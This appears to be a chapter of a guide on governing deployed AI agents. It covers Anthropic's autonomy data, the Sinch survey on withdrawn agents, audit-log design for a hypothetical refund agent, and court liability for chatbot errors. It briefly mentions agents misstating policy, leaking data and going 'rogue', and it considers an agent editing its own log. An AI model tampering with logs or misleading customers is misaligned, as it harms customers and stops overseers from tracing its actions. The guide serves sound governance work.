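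A company can reduce an agent's authority only if someone else can do the work. Lowering the retailer's ceiling from $400 back to $100 would give the clerks 55 more requests a day, which would take five and a half hours to review. If the retailer has moved those clerks to other jobs, a manager will be reluctant to lower the ceiling even when the evidence supports doing so. The retailer should therefore keep enough trained staff to take over the work and count their wages as part of the agent's cost.

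### How users widened one agent's authority

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) shows how an agent's authority can grow without a formal decision. The study used records from Claude Code and about a million tool calls by agents other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

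Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily show careful supervision. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more help.

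The figures also may not show individual users becoming more trusting. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The product's default was manual approval at the time but has since changed.

For the other companies' agents, Claude assessed each tool call from its context. It estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% had a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the result later in the customer's own software, or whether an action was part of a test.

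The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to any particular agent. Software development accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task. Suppose the refund agent makes five calls in each case: it finds the order, reads earlier claims, labels the case, pays the customer and writes to her. The last two are hard or impossible to undo, so its share is 40%.

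Such data can show what is common among one vendor's customers and, if the grading method stays the same, whether agents are moving into riskier work. They can't show how often agents make mistakes or whether the people involved would catch them. Anthropic also uses the study to argue that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the low catch rates in its later experiment are a separate reason to doubt such a requirement.

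### The survey of withdrawn agents

The widely repeated figure that three-quarters of companies have withdrawn or shut down an AI agent comes from a survey by Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure to businesses. Sinch (2026) announced the result on 13 May. *Enterprise AI Agent Governance*, an article by the software developer Redwerk, credits the figure to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, which names the Sinch survey as its source.

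Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports the following answers to a survey question about whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of leaked personal data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of a hallucination or a risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because nobody could audit what the agent did | 16.8% |
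| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

The four "yes" answers add up to 74%. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes the sample as 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries who were responsible for AI in customer communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey excluded organisations that neither used such AI nor planned to. An independent panel company recruited the respondents, and Sinch paid for the research.

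Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that already had an agent in use had withdrawn one. These organisations made up 62% of the sample, so about 46% of all the organisations surveyed had withdrawn an agent. The press release's "74% of enterprises" is therefore misleading.

The question also covers very different events, because a company answers "yes" if it has ever withdrawn an agent. A company with 30 agents that switched one off for an afternoon counts the same as one that abandoned its only agent. The invented retailer would answer "yes" after the clearance incident, although it lost only $520 and soon restored the agent. The survey doesn't show what share of agents failed, how much harm they did or how many were later restored.

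The share was higher, at 81%, among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature. Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* argues that these companies notice failures that others miss. That may be right, but they may also run more agents, or have improved their safeguards because of an earlier failure. The survey can't separate these explanations. Sinch also suggests, without direct evidence, that companies with no withdrawals probably have the same failure rate.

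Some respondents may not know about withdrawals at their companies: 77% of technical leaders reported them, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes that companies need better infrastructure of this kind.

The survey is reasonable evidence that withdrawing an agent is common at large companies, so a company should plan for it. A withdrawal may show that the safeguards worked, so it would be more useful to measure the time between an agent's first wrong action and its withdrawal, and the harm done in that time, than to count withdrawals.

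### The owner and the log

Each agent needs a named owner who can reduce its authority without approval. At the refund desk, this could be the head of customer service, with a deputy for weekends. She shouldn't be able to increase the agent's authority alone, because her department saves money when the agent does more. Someone in finance could check the audit and approve the increase. Redwerk recommends recording a named approver for every tool and credential, and regularly comparing the agent's current permissions with those it had at launch. Redwerk sells this kind of work, but the comparison takes little effort and would reveal a temporary permission that someone forgot to remove.

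The owner can't explain an action if the log is incomplete. Ordinary monitoring may show that the payment system accepted a refund request, but not whether the refund was right. Sinch recommends keeping the full input and output of every tool call, because a summary omits details that an investigator may need.

| Question after a wrong refund | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The tool, order, amount, card and time, and the payment system's reply |
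| What information did it use? | The customer's message and every record it read, as they were at that moment |
| Which version was running? | The versions of the model, instructions, tools and returns policy |
| Why did the software allow it? | The rule that applied, the running totals and the agent's ceiling |
| Who approved it? | The clerk's name, the time and what her screen showed |
| Who gave the agent this authority? | The person who approved the ceiling, the date and the audit behind it |

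The agent must not be able to edit the log. The log will contain personal data, so the retailer has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it. To test the log, the owner can pick a random refund from last month and ask someone who had no part in it to reconstruct what happened from the log. If that person has to ask the agent for an explanation, the log is incomplete.

### The company's liability

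Companies can't usually avoid responsibility by blaming their software. In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had promised a discount the airline didn't offer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

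Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer contained a link to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The tribunal decided Moffatt's case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't make a company liable for every mistake. Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and he had reasonably relied on it. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. A company with records of its tests might have a better defence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reads the decision more broadly, saying it established that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf.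 But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools.

In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

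Both rulings concern statements, and there seems to be no court ruling yet on harm from an agent's own action, such as closing the wrong customer's account. A company that is responsible for its chatbot's promise would probably struggle to disown a payment or deletion made by software it gave access to. It is less clear how much care a company would need to take to avoid liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which even a careful company has to pay.

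Insurance may cover part of the risk. PYMNTS reports that in 2025 Lloyd's of London introduced policies, through a startup called Armilla, that cover claims by customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product.

Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their controls, because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. In a customer's lawsuit, the retailer's audits and logs would become evidence. If they showed that reversals had doubled for three weeks while the ceiling stayed at $400, they would help the customer's case more than the retailer's.
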